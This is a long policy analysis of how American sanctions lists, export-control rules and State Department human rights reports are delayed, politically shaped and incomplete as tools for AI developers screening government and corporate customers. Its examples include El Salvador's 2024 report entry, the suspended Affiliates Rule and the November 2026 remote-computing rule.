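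Readers can easily mistake the absence of abuses from an old or incomplete report for evidence that none occurred. CGRS describes an immigration judge who decided that an asylum seeker could safely move elsewhere in their home country, partly because the *Country Reports* did not mention nationwide violence against similar people, although other reliable evidence in the case did. A compliance officer who finds nothing about a ministry in the latest edition could make the same mistake, especially if the arrests began after the period that edition covers.

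### Staff and revisions

People disagree about why the edition covering 2024 took so long. The Washington Examiner's *State Department releases first human rights report after reshuffling* blames cuts in the bureau that produces the reports. A senior official told ABC News (2025) that the new administration had inherited a draft reflecting its predecessor's priorities, and that revising it and making sure it was readable and factual took several months. CGRS says the State Department held the reports back to align them with the administration's ideology.

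Revision seems to explain more of that edition's delay than staffing does. CBS News' *State Dept. human rights reports scale back criticism of El Salvador* reports that officials had largely completed the drafts by the end of the Biden administration, in January 2025. A short-staffed bureau could still have taken longer to revise them.

In 2018 the department's inspector general found the bureau's processes for producing the reports "generally effective". The bureau still often published them a month or two after the deadline, which suggests that part of the delay comes from passing drafts between embassies and several offices in Washington. Staffing may matter more for later editions. The Congressional Research Service says that the 2025 reorganisation closed most of the bureau's offices, including most of the regional offices whose staff followed human rights in particular countries. The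 department reportedly issued its instructions for the edition covering 2025 in November of that year, about three months before the reports were due.

The department's annual report on human trafficking has also been late. It was due on 30 June 2025, but more than two dozen Democratic lawmakers were still asking for it in September, according to the news outlet NOTUS, which linked the delay to the reorganisation and staff cuts. The next edition was also late if the same deadline applied, since the State Department's *Release of the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2026) is dated 8 October, 100 days after 30 June. Two late reports from one department make a shortage of capacity more plausible but don't prove it.

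Capacity at Commerce is harder to judge from the outside. Nine months without a new name on the Entity List could mean that too few people were preparing cases, or that senior officials did not want to add any. More staff would help only in the first situation.

### Leaving a list

The fourth delay, in removing names from a list, is the most likely to hurt an honest customer. A company might change owners or drop a military contract and still wait years for the government to remove it, especially from the Entity List, where one agency's opposition can be enough to keep it there. In the meantime, a developer may have to refuse the company even if there is excellent evidence of the change.

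The date of a removal is also weak evidence of when a party's conduct changed, or whether it did. Xiaomi came off the Pentagon's list because a court found the case against it weak, so there may have been no misconduct to correct. Rodríguez came off the sanctions list about three months after the American government recognised her as head of state. The senators say the administration gave no explanation, and that abuses in Venezuela have not lessened. From 1 April 2026, a developer could no longer cite sanctions against her as a reason to refuse her business, but it could not tell from the removal whether her government would use a model to find its critics.

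Screening software also has to be updated when names are removed from a list. A developer that uses an old copy will keep refusing people the government has since removed, and because nobody fines it for that, it may be slower to notice than if it had missed an addition.

### What the extra time buys

Some of the delay is useful because investigators need time to check whether two companies with similar names are the same one, whether a contract involved surveillance, and whether a rival planted an allegation. A few more weeks of checking might have shown Pentagon officials that their case against Xiaomi was weak.

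A delay makes a listing more accurate only if the agency uses the time to check the case. It adds to due process only if the company can use the time to see the allegations and answer them, but a company usually learns of an Entity List decision only after the committee has made it.

How much error to accept in return for speed depends partly on how quickly the government corrects its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency could list the same 90 guilty companies after either 24 months or 6, but that the faster process would also list 10 innocent companies instead of 2. The faster process takes 18 months of access away from each guilty company:

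90 × 18 = 1,620 months

It also produces eight more mistakes. If an innocent company needs 24 months to get off the list, those mistakes add this much wrongful exclusion:

8 × 24 = 192 months

Faster listing is then worthwhile unless a month of wrongful exclusion does more than about eight times as much harm as a month of access for a guilty company. If removal took four months, as it did for Xiaomi, the extra mistakes would add only 32 months of wrongful exclusion, and the threshold would rise from eight times to about fifty. An agency that wants to list companies faster should therefore speed up removals as well.

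Measuring the lag properly would require records that governments mostly don't publish. For each company, a researcher would need to know when the first credible public evidence appeared, when an agency opened a file, when it proposed a listing, and when the vote took place. The researcher would also need to know which companies the agency considered but didn't list, how many listings later proved mistaken, and what the guilty companies bought before they were listed.

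Comparing fast listings with slow ones wouldn't show whether delay improves accuracy, because officials probably move fastest when the evidence is clearest. Fast listings could contain few mistakes even if rushing the difficult cases would produce many. A better test would be to study what happened after a sudden change unrelated to the strength of the cases, such as a new legal deadline or a large increase in staff. If listings came sooner and courts and agencies reversed no more of them than before, the earlier delay probably did little to improve accuracy.

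## How far politics shapes the lists

An agency with enough staff and good evidence may still leave a company off a list because its government wants something from the company's home country. It may add or remove a company for similar reasons. A listing, omission or removal is **politicised** if the reason for it lies outside the list's stated criteria. Error alone doesn't count, so the poor quality of the Pentagon's two-page memo on Xiaomi doesn't show that the listing was politicised. Haste could explain the memo as easily as political pressure could.

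Outsiders rarely see officials' motives, so they have to infer them from other evidence. A publicly announced bargain is close to proof of a political motive. A sudden change in what an agency writes about a country is good evidence, provided independent observers saw no matching change in the country itself. Statistics on hundreds of cases can show that a government treats its friends more gently, but not that it did so in any particular case. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a summit or a round of trade talks is nearly always coming up.

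### El Salvador in two editions

Since March 2022, El Salvador has been under a "state of exception", emergency rules that let the police arrest suspected gang members without the usual evidence. By July 2023, the government had detained almost 72,000 people under it. The U.S. State Department's *2023 Country Report on Human Rights Practices* listed credible reports of unlawful killings, enforced disappearances, torture and life-threatening prison conditions. But the summary of El Salvador's entry in the department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* stated, "There were no credible reports of significant human rights abuses."

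That summary opens by saying that the human rights situation did not change significantly during the year. If that is true, the abuses of 2023 continued, and the clean verdict is wrong. The rest of the entry also contradicts the verdict by mentioning several reports of unlawful killings by the government or its agents.

| Subject | Edition on 2023 | Edition on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Killings | Two human rights groups' counts of deaths in custody (79 and 71), with the number that looked violent | "Several reports", with no human rights group's count |
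| Salvadoran officials' figure for deaths in prison since March 2022 | 143, announced in June 2023 | 115, announced in July 2024 |
| Torture | Credible reports, including beatings and electric shocks | "Some complaints of mistreatment", mostly counted by the police |
| Detainees whose families had no news of them | 1,376 cases followed by one human rights group | Eight complaints to the state ombudsperson |
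| Surveillance | Digital monitoring without a warrant; allegations that the government collected private messages | No mention |

A running total of deaths can't fall, so the two Salvadoran officials either counted different things or made a mistake. The State Department printed the lower figure without comment. It also stopped citing Cristosal and Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, the local groups whose counts appeared in the earlier edition, and took most of its numbers on abuse from the Salvadoran state.

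Conditions in El Salvador don't seem to have improved enough to explain the change. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; El Salvador 2024* describes continuing arbitrary detention, inhumane prisons, reports of torture and the government's failure to act.

The surveillance material would matter most to an AI developer. If Bukit Lane's client were El Salvador's interior ministry, a compliance officer would have learned from the earlier edition, but not from the newer one, that prosecutors could monitor people digitally without a warrant and that the government had allegedly tracked journalists and political opponents.

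CBS News notes that El Salvador had agreed to detain migrants deported from the United States. This may well explain the gentler summary, but other entries don't fit that explanation. The department reported killings, disappearances and torture in Libya, which CBS News also describes as a deportation partner. Human Rights Watch's statement *US* (2025) accuses the department of whitewashing, but acknowledges that the department also described serious abuses in South Sudan, where the administration had deported people, and in Rwanda, where it had agreed to send 250. Hungary received the same clean verdict as El Salvador, a year after the department had criticised its corruption and restrictions on the media. Friendship with the administration fits these cases better than deportation agreements do, though not perfectly.

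The department had treated El Salvador gently before. In both editions, it credited the government with "credible steps" to punish abusive officials. The Salvadoran news outlet El Faro pointed out in *US Tries Not to Offend Bukele in Annual Human Rights Report* that the edition covering 2023 also described impunity in the prison service. It attributed the contradiction to the Biden administration's wish for better relations with President Nayib Bukele. In the late 1980s, Congress's auditors found that the department had excused abuses in El Salvador, Guatemala and the Philippines because their governments promised to do better.

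### The cuts and the department's defence

The department also removed whole subjects from the edition covering 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, the edition no longer has dedicated discussions of fair trials, privacy, freedom of movement, elections, or freedom of assembly and association beyond workers' rights. CBS News found no references to discrimination against LGBTQ people and much less on corruption and gender-based violence. Freedom House's *Assessing the Damage from Changes to the US State Department's Human Rights* (2025) also lists prison conditions and retaliation against human rights defenders among the omissions, and reports that the department cut the country reports to less than half their previous length. Freedom House also notes that businesses have often used the reports to assess risk.

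The department said it had "streamlined" the reports to make them more useful and closer to what the law requires. A senior official told reporters that the new structure removed redundancies and that American policy on human rights "has not changed". Some members of Congress liked the shorter format. The department's legal argument is also reasonable. The statute doesn't explicitly require many of the missing subjects, though it does ask for a "full and complete report" on internationally recognised rights.

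A cut that applies equally to every country makes the reports less useful without making them biased. But Amnesty International said in a statement carried by Global News that the department had also made arbitrary omissions within the remaining sections, depending on the country. The treatment of governments at odds with the administration supports Amnesty's claim. The department wrote that human rights had worsened in the United Kingdom, citing restrictions on speech, and gave similar assessments of Germany and France, which administration officials had already accused of censorship. Daily Sabah reports that the department found a significant worsening in South Africa, where President Trump had taken up the cause of the white minority, and criticised Brazil for restricting online content.

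The department's defence that it was keeping to the statute can't explain both the cuts and the additions. The department also wrote that it had aligned the reports with the administration's executive orders, which aren't among the statute's criteria. In November 2025 it reportedly told embassies that the next edition should cover diversity policies, gender-transition surgery among children, and the prevalence of abortion, none of which the statute requires.

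In this edition, the department still reported significant abuses in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and criticised their governments for failing to punish those responsible. Human Rights Watch found gaps even here, such as the failure to acknowledge how widely Russia imprisons people for political reasons, but a developer would get the right general warning about all four countries.

Zhu and Van Schaack, in *The Trump Administration's Subversion of the State Department's Human Rights Reporting*, tried to measure the change in tone. They found that evaluative words such as "systematic" and "widespread" appeared roughly 70 to 80 percent less often than a year earlier. Shorter reports account for part of that drop, but if the text shrank by half, the rate per page still fell by 40 to 60 percent. They used ChatGPT for the comparison and, after it invented some quotations, checked its results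 against the originals. Van Schaack isn't a neutral judge, because she was an ambassador in the Biden administration and her office had contributed to the earlier reports.

### Older bias, measured

Researchers have long looked for favouritism by comparing the State Department's reports with Amnesty International's. They often score the reports on the Political Terror Scale, which Clark and Sikkink (2010) describe in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*. Coders read each organisation's entry on a country and rate it from 1 to 5, where 1 means that the rule of law prevails and political violence is very rare or absent, and 5 means that terror has spread to the whole population.

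In 2001 Poe, Carey and Vazquez statistically compared the US State Department's human rights reports with Amnesty International's. According to Barnes (2019), in *What Matters When Writing Wrongs*, they found that the department favoured American allies and trading partners, and thought presidents' ideologies might have affected the reports. But the two sets of reports could differ without any favouritism, either because embassies know more about friendly countries than Amnesty does or because Amnesty is harsher about the kinds of countries that become American allies.

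Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott (2009), in *The Strategic Determinants of U.S. Human Rights Reporting*, addressed some of these alternatives by using the end of the Cold War, which lowered allies' strategic value to the United States for reasons unrelated to how their police behaved. They measured the gap between the department's reports and Amnesty's, then compared it for Cold War allies and other countries, before and after the Cold War ended. They identified allies by how consistently a country voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016).

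Suppose, with invented scores, that during the Cold War the department rated allies 0.6 points less repressive than Amnesty did, and other countries 0.1 points less repressive. After the Cold War the gaps are 0.2 for the former allies and still 0.1 for the others. The estimated favour to allies is then:

(0.6 − 0.1) − (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.4 points

The subtraction removes any constant difference, whether Amnesty is always harsher about every country or just about these allies. Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott found that being a Cold War ally made the department's reports on a country significantly more favorable relative to Amnesty's.

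The method still assumes that Amnesty didn't change its treatment of American allies at the same moment, which isn't certain. In *Transnational Information Politics*, Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) found that how much Amnesty wrote about a country from 1986 to 2000 depended partly on human rights conditions, but also on the country's power, its media profile and whether it received American military aid. If Amnesty wrote more about American-armed governments during the Cold War, some of the measured favouritism could have come from that extra attention.

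Differences in report length probably wouldn't explain much of the 0.4-point gap. Clark and Sikkink found that longer reports tend to get worse scores even after accounting for the level of abuse. But Haschke, Gibney and Arnon found in a working paper, which Barnes summarises, that an extra 1,000 words in a State Department report went with a score only 0.09 points worse on average. If Amnesty's reports behave similarly, a 0.4-point gap would take more than 4,000 extra words per country.

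Favouritism can also keep abuses out of a country report, because the report can't include abuses that an embassy never looked for. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* examined American diplomatic cables and found far more about human rights in Latin America than in the Middle East, even though governments in both regions tended to be repressive. The State Department's interest in human rights was most strongly associated with an allied country's position in the Cold War, such as whether it lay well within the American sphere or where the two superpowers were competing intensely.

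Foreign governments can also buy some influence by hiring lobbyists. In *Nudging the Needle*, as summarised by PoliSciData, Pevehouse and Vabulas matched the department's reports from 1976 to 2012 with the records that American law requires from foreign governments' lobbyists. More lobbying went with more favourable reports, measured against either Amnesty's reports or the department's own from the year before. They estimated that lobbying raised the chance of a more favourable report by as much as 25 percent. The true effect could be smaller, because a country might lobby more when it has real reforms to advertise.

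The complaints continued after the Cold War. In testimony to Congress, the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights (2003) said that the department had "flinched" in its reports on Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Uzbekistan. The committee blamed political interference, particularly in the coverage of subjects such as fair trials, where the United States itself had become vulnerable to criticism. So a developer can't avoid political interference by using an edition from before 2025, although the older editions contain more of the evidence.

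### A rule traded for rare earths

Export controls are the clearest case of bargaining. On 29 September 2025, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, released the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. The rule also covered companies owned by parties on Commerce's list of military end users and by some people under Treasury sanctions. For the first time, the restrictions applied automatically to a listed company's subsidiary, even if the subsidiary had no entry of its own.

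The rule lasted six weeks. On 30 October, after trade negotiations with China, the United States announced a one-year pause. In return, China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, for the same period (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). BIS did not mention China in its Federal Register notice (2025). It wrote only that it would keep evaluating American national security and foreign policy interests related to these subsidiaries.

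A subsidiary that was subject to the restrictions on 9 November was free of them on 10 November, with the same owners, staff and customers. The suspension also covered subsidiaries of listed companies outside China, so a listed Russian firm's subsidiary benefited from a deal that didn't involve Russia. BIS expected 245 fewer licence applications during the year. That isn't many, but it leaves out sales that exporters would have abandoned without applying.

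The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026. The day before, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept it suspended until 10 January 2027, again without giving a reason. That same day, China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of measures against certain American companies by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that the ministry attributed this to the latest trade talks. The matching dates and the Chinese explanation make it very likely that the American extension was part of the same arrangement.

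The only evidence linking the trade truce to the nine months without a new name on the Entity List is that both began in October 2025. The exchange involving the Affiliates Rule is documented, but nobody has published a promise to stop listing companies.

### The list that appeared for minutes

On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and others to its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, then withdrew the list minutes later without explanation. Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reports that shares in the affected companies moved sharply and that analysts couldn't tell what the administration intended. The list then reappeared, but the Pentagon had withdrawn it again by the evening of 14 February, according to Caixin Global's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days*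 (2026).

President Trump was due to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in early April. Herald Business reports speculation that the Pentagon wanted to avoid friction before the meeting. Trump asked for a postponement because of the Iran war, and the two leaders met in Beijing on 15 and 16 May. The Pentagon published the list about three weeks later, on 8 June. It named 188 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and BYD.

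The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026) notes that the June list matched the February one except for the memory-chip makers YMTC and CXMT, which were on the 2025 list, missing in February and back in June. People who favour a harder line on China had criticised their absence. The Pentagon may have withdrawn the February list because somebody had left the two companies off by mistake, or because somebody objected to a deliberate decision to remove them.

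A correction involving two companies shouldn't have taken 115 days, so the summit probably affected when the list came out. But if the Pentagon had been determined to protect the summit, it probably wouldn't have submitted the list in February, unless one office acted before another found out. An internal message or a former official's account could settle the question. The delay would also be hard to dismiss as coincidence if the Pentagon repeatedly held back its lists before meetings with Chinese leaders and published them promptly in other years.

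Politics may have determined when Alibaba was listed, but not whether it met the criteria. The Pentagon described Alibaba and Baidu as contributors to China's defence industry with links to the country's industry ministry. Both companies say they provide only civilian products and services. WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology firm that was also newly listed, called its designation "clearly a mistake". The suspicious timing of a listing is not evidence for or against any of these claims. But if the Pentagon had already decided by February that Alibaba met the criteria, a developer checking the official list in April would not have known.

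### Foreign policy as a lawful purpose

A defender of the lists can reply that some of them are meant to be partly political. The export-control statute lets the government list foreign parties that threaten American national security and foreign policy. If suspending the Affiliates Rule gets American factories, including weapons factories, the rare earths they need, the country may be safer overall. Elected officials, not compliance teams, are supposed to make that kind of trade-off.

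This reply works well for the Entity List, because foreign policy is one of its stated criteria. That criterion is so broad that few listings or removals would count as politicised. The reply works less well for the Section 1260H list, which Congress based on facts about a company's operations and military ties. It fails for the human rights reports, because Congress asked for a full account of conditions in each country to decide how to respond, and adjusting that account to please a friendly government defeats its purpose.

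Sanctions are harder to classify, because a president can write the criteria as well as apply them. The United States removed Delcy Rodríguez from its sanctions list soon after recognising her as Venezuela's head of state. Working with a new government is an ordinary aim of foreign policy, but the dates suggest that she was removed because of the recognition and not because of her record on the abuses covered by the original order.

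The reply justifies obeying a list, but not using it to judge whether a customer is dangerous, because a trade deal doesn't make a customer safer. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a developer may lawfully serve a listed company's subsidiary, but the suspension gives it no new information about the subsidiary's risk.

When a developer uses a list or report as evidence of danger, it matters which way the politics would push. Criticism of a friend is fairly reliable, because the government had a reason to keep quiet. Praise of a friend is worth much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all governments seriously abuse human rights, and that the State Department gives a clean summary to 90 percent of those that don't. It also gives one to 10 percent of abusive governments that it has no reason to favour, but to 60 percent of abusive friends. If half of each group is abusive,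 the chance that a government with a clean summary is abusive is:

- no reason to favour it: 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90) = 10 percent
- friend: 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.90) = 40 percent

A developer reading a clean summary should therefore ask how much Washington wants from that government before deciding how much more to read.

### Adding other governments' lists

If one government's friendships distort its lists, consulting several governments seems like an obvious remedy. EEAS's *EU Annual Reports on Human Rights and Democracy* collects the European Union's own country reports. European diplomats have no particular reason to describe El Salvador favorably in return for its taking in people deported from the United States.

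But governments' biases cancel out only when they differ. Europe and the United States share many allies and worry about many of the same adversaries, and both may be lenient toward a government that helps them control migration. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes accusations of double standards in the EU's foreign policy and says the EU's focus on deterring migration has undermined its values. If a developer finds that European and US reports are both lenient toward such a government, the reports may reflect a shared bias.

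Combining lists mechanically makes things worse. A developer could refuse anyone whom any government has listed. If five governments each listed 2 percent of innocent companies for political reasons, independently of one another, that developer would refuse nearly 10 percent of them:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

A developer that enforced every government's lists would be drawn into other countries' trade disputes. In April 2025, China put 11 American entities on its "unreliable entity list", which bars them from trade with China and new investment there. An American developer that treated this list like its own government's would have to refuse those entities as customers because of a dispute between China and the United States. If the developer instead refused only companies that every government had listed, an abusive company could keep its access as long as one friendly government left it off its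 list.

Human rights groups avoid some of these problems because they have no trade deals to protect. They have other limits, including Amnesty's uneven attention to different countries. Clark and Sikkink also compared truth commissions' records of killings and disappearances in five Latin American countries with scores based on reports by Amnesty and the State Department. The scores tended to stay at their worst levels once abuse had become severe, so a developer who relied on them could be slow to trust a government that had improved.

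News coverage isn't fully independent of government policy either. Qian and Yanagizawa (2010), in *Watchdog or Lapdog?*, found that American strategic objectives reduced coverage of allies' abuses in six national newspapers during the Cold War. A compliance officer who checked a State Department report that omitted an ally's abuses against the American press could have found them missing there too, and taken that as confirmation of the report.

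Sources that look separate can also rest on the same evidence. The State Department used Cristosal's figures on El Salvador in its edition covering 2023, and Amnesty also draws on local human rights organisations. If both repeat one group's count of deaths, the developer still has only one count. If they disagree, as they do about El Salvador in 2024, the developer knows which claims to check, and the next step is to find out who visited the prisons, interviewed the former detainees or examined the bodies.

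## What the lists leave out

Even if a government kept its lists up to date and free of political interference, a developer that checked them for Bukit Lane's client, the interior ministry, might learn nothing useful. The government may never have considered listing the ministry. It may have listed the ministry but restricted only some dealings with it, such as shipments of goods. Or it may have described the country as a whole without looking closely at the ministry.

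### Parties nobody has named

Many of the missing entities are police forces and intelligence services. Commerce has put police bodies from Xinjiang on the Entity List, but most of the world's police are on no American list, however they behave. In November 2021 Commerce listed NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, for supplying the spyware to foreign governments that used it against journalists, activists and officials. It did not list the agencies that did the spying. A government has a reason to stop at the supplier, because listing a friendly country's intelligence service causes a much bigger row.

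The lists almost entirely omit American agencies. The Entity List covers foreign parties, and the State Department doesn't write a human rights report on the United States. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reports that the Pentagon ended an agreement with Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic could not have based that refusal on a list, so it had to decide for itself what a government customer might do with the model.

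The lists also leave out new companies, because nobody can list a company on its first day of business. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes ALX Solutions, a Californian company whose operators American prosecutors accuse of illegally exporting AI chips to China. The operators formed it 20 days after the licence requirement for those chips began. Morrison Foerster advise banks to look closely at recently formed companies that start moving large sums soon after a new export control. That is sensible, but a developer sees thousands of new companies, nearly all of them formed for ordinary reasons.

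Individuals are even harder to screen than companies. A company has owners, directors and an entry in a register, while a person who signs up for a chatbot may supply only a name, an email address and a payment card. If that person has never been sanctioned, even a perfect name check will find nothing, whatever they intend to do.

### Why sanctions reach a hosted model

When a developer finds a customer on a list, it still has to check whether the restriction covers what it sells. SDN List restrictions nearly always do. Sanctions are meant to cut a person off from the American economy, so the orders behind them typically forbid Americans to provide "funds, goods, or services" to a blocked person. Apple broke the rules by hosting and selling apps for SIS d.o.o., the Slovenian company it failed to match, even though it shipped the company nothing. Answering a blocked person's questions with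 a hosted model is also a service. The sanctions on Iran likewise cover services supplied to the country.

A developer would be taking a considerable risk if it relied on American sanctions law's exemption for "information or informational materials", such as books and films, to offer a chatbot in a sanctioned country. The Treasury's regulations for Iran exclude material that was not fully created when the transaction took place, and a chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks.

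### Why export law mostly doesn't

Export law mainly covers goods, software and technology that move across borders. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers. As Reddie puts it, "What crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology."

BIS decided in a January 2009 advisory opinion that cloud computing falls outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS took a similar view of letting foreigners remotely use software on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A customer typing questions into a hosted model seems to meet those conditions, unless an answer contains controlled technology, such as restricted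 technical data about a weapon.

Export law does restrict some services. Americans need a licence to support work on weapons of mass destruction, or to support the military-intelligence agencies of certain countries, including China and Russia, even if they export nothing. A developer that knowingly gave such an agency an account would need a licence. But an ordinary company's listing on the Entity List restricts only the supply of items, not services.

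The order of 12 June 2026, which cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, did not fit this scheme. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented extension of export controls to models and to providing access to them. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that an advanced model is exactly the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument for letting Commerce control the weights, but a weaker one for treating every conversation with the model as an export of the model.

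The Harvard Law Review essay on the order considers a way around this difficulty. Export law also covers the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner, and a developer releases each answer to the user who receives it. But Commerce's letter named the models, not any controlled information in their answers, and BIS has said that potential access to technology isn't a release of it. The essay suggests that Commerce could instead have classified the models as controlled items.

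BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a classification for model weights and placed controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. In June 2026, as Chris McGuire pointed out on ChinaTalk, the administration introduced new controls on models by private letter while declining to enforce the existing ones.

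R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This seems wrong for hosted models. The developer's server is a better chokepoint than a port, because the developer can refuse any request and cut off a customer it has already admitted. Anthropic controlled access to its models, but had to switch them off for everybody because it could not tell which users were foreign.

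Commerce withdrew the order before any court ruled on it, so the question remains open. BIS's older opinions suggest that, unless another letter arrives, a developer can serve an Entity List company through a hosted model without a licence. The administration also has a framework for access to advanced models, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that it was still unpublished and that nobody outside could be sure which models it covered.

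### The remote-computing rule of November 2026

A new BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 does cover some computing over the internet. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the limits on shipments of advanced chips.

The rule requires a licence from anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries form Country Group D:5, which includes China, and BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China.

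Suppose a company in Shanghai owns a holding company in Singapore, which owns a software firm in Malaysia. The Malaysian firm counts as Chinese under the rule, whether or not any of the three is on a list, because the company at the top of the chain is in Shanghai. Bukit Lane probably wouldn't count, since a 30 percent shareholder in Hong Kong is not normally a parent. A group that moved its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore might not count either, even with the same staff and shareholders.

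BIS already used this test for shipments. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that a Chinese group's foreign subsidiaries, in any country, need a licence to receive the chips. The November rule applies the same idea to renting them.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 of them:

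989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between data centres that it runs as a single system, because their capacity counts together. A data centre that starts serving these customers after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS will decide applications case by case. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because the bureau doesn't think they pose the same threat. BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

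The November rule leaves most decisions about access to finished models to the developer. In July, it became public that OpenAI and Google were selling access to their models to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Under the rule, an overseas data centre would need a licence to rent any of these subsidiaries a thousand H100s, but BIS set no equivalent requirement for a developer that sells them access to a model. A model running on chips that never left the United States appears to be outside the rule entirely.

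A lawyer could argue that a very large customer of a model hosted abroad gets "direct or indirect access" to the computing power behind it, which is the phrase BIS uses. But few customers would come near the threshold. Take the 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in Alibaba's alleged distillation campaign, and suppose, with invented figures, that each kept one chip busy for ten seconds and that the campaign lasted 90 days. It would have occupied about 37 chips on average:

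28,800,000 × 10 ÷ 86,400 ÷ 90 ≈ 37

Even if each exchange had taken ten times as much computing, the campaign would have reached only about half the threshold. Measuring computing is a reasonable way to find somebody training a large model but a poor way to find somebody copying one. It would also miss a police force that needs only a few thousand answers to identify its critics.

The November rule that tightened BIS's control of rented chips also formally abolished the 2025 classification for model weights, which was the only entry in BIS's regulations written specifically for AI models.

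### Bills in Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the bill would expressly extend export-control law to foreigners' remote access to advanced computing infrastructure where their use of it poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill doesn't appear to have become law. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

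Passing the bill would mainly settle whether Commerce has the power to act. BIS would still have to write rules saying which customers need a licence, and somebody would have to decide whether asking a model a question counts as using the infrastructure it runs on.

Congress could also put such a measure in the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed versions of the 2027 bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). A narrower bill from October would have the government's standards institute help American companies counter foreign campaigns to copy their models through distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Such guidance could help developers catch distillers, but it wouldn't cover which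 customers they should serve.

### When the source describes a whole country

Human rights reports and country scores cover nearly every foreign country, so they avoid the problem of unnamed parties. But they mostly describe the country as a whole, while the developer is deciding about one ministry, laboratory or person.

Judging countries as a whole can cause errors in both directions. A country might have free elections, independent courts and a border police force that beats migrants. Freedom House might score it 85 out of 100, and a developer that relied on the score would give the border police access. A dictatorship might have a competent weather service. A developer that refused the whole country would deny the weather service a tool for forecasting floods, which would harm people who had no say in their government.

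A good country report sometimes names the agency responsible, as the senators' letter on Venezuela named two intelligence services. But intelligence services are the least likely to appear in enough detail, because they work in secret and may not even publish their budgets.

### Four customers

The table shows what a developer would learn about four invented customers, none of which is on any list:

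- An **interior ministry**, in a country outside the export groups of concern, runs the national police. It wants to find people who might organise protests.
- A **university laboratory** in China studies soil and wants help analysing crop data.
- A **startup** in Portugal is a month old and has two founders. It wants to search clients' websites for security flaws.
- A city **police force** in Ohio wants to combine residents' social media posts and car movements into profiles.

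| Source | Interior ministry | University laboratory | Startup | Police force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List and country sanctions | No match | No match; China is not under a full embargo | No match for the company or its founders | No match |
| Entity List | No match | No match, though other Chinese universities are listed | No match | Cannot be listed; only foreign parties are |
| Section 1260H list | Not relevant | Not relevant; it covers companies | No match | Not relevant |
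| Export country groups | No particular concern | Restricted destination for many items | Favoured destination | Not relevant |
| November 2026 rule | Not relevant | Matters only if it uses a very large amount of computing power abroad | Not relevant without a parent in a restricted country | Not relevant |
| Country Reports | A chapter on the country, perhaps with little on surveillance | Serious abuses by China's government; nothing on the laboratory | A chapter on Portugal; nothing on the founders | No chapter on the United States |
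| Developers' own country rules | Usually admitted | Refused by the leading American developers | Admitted | Admitted |
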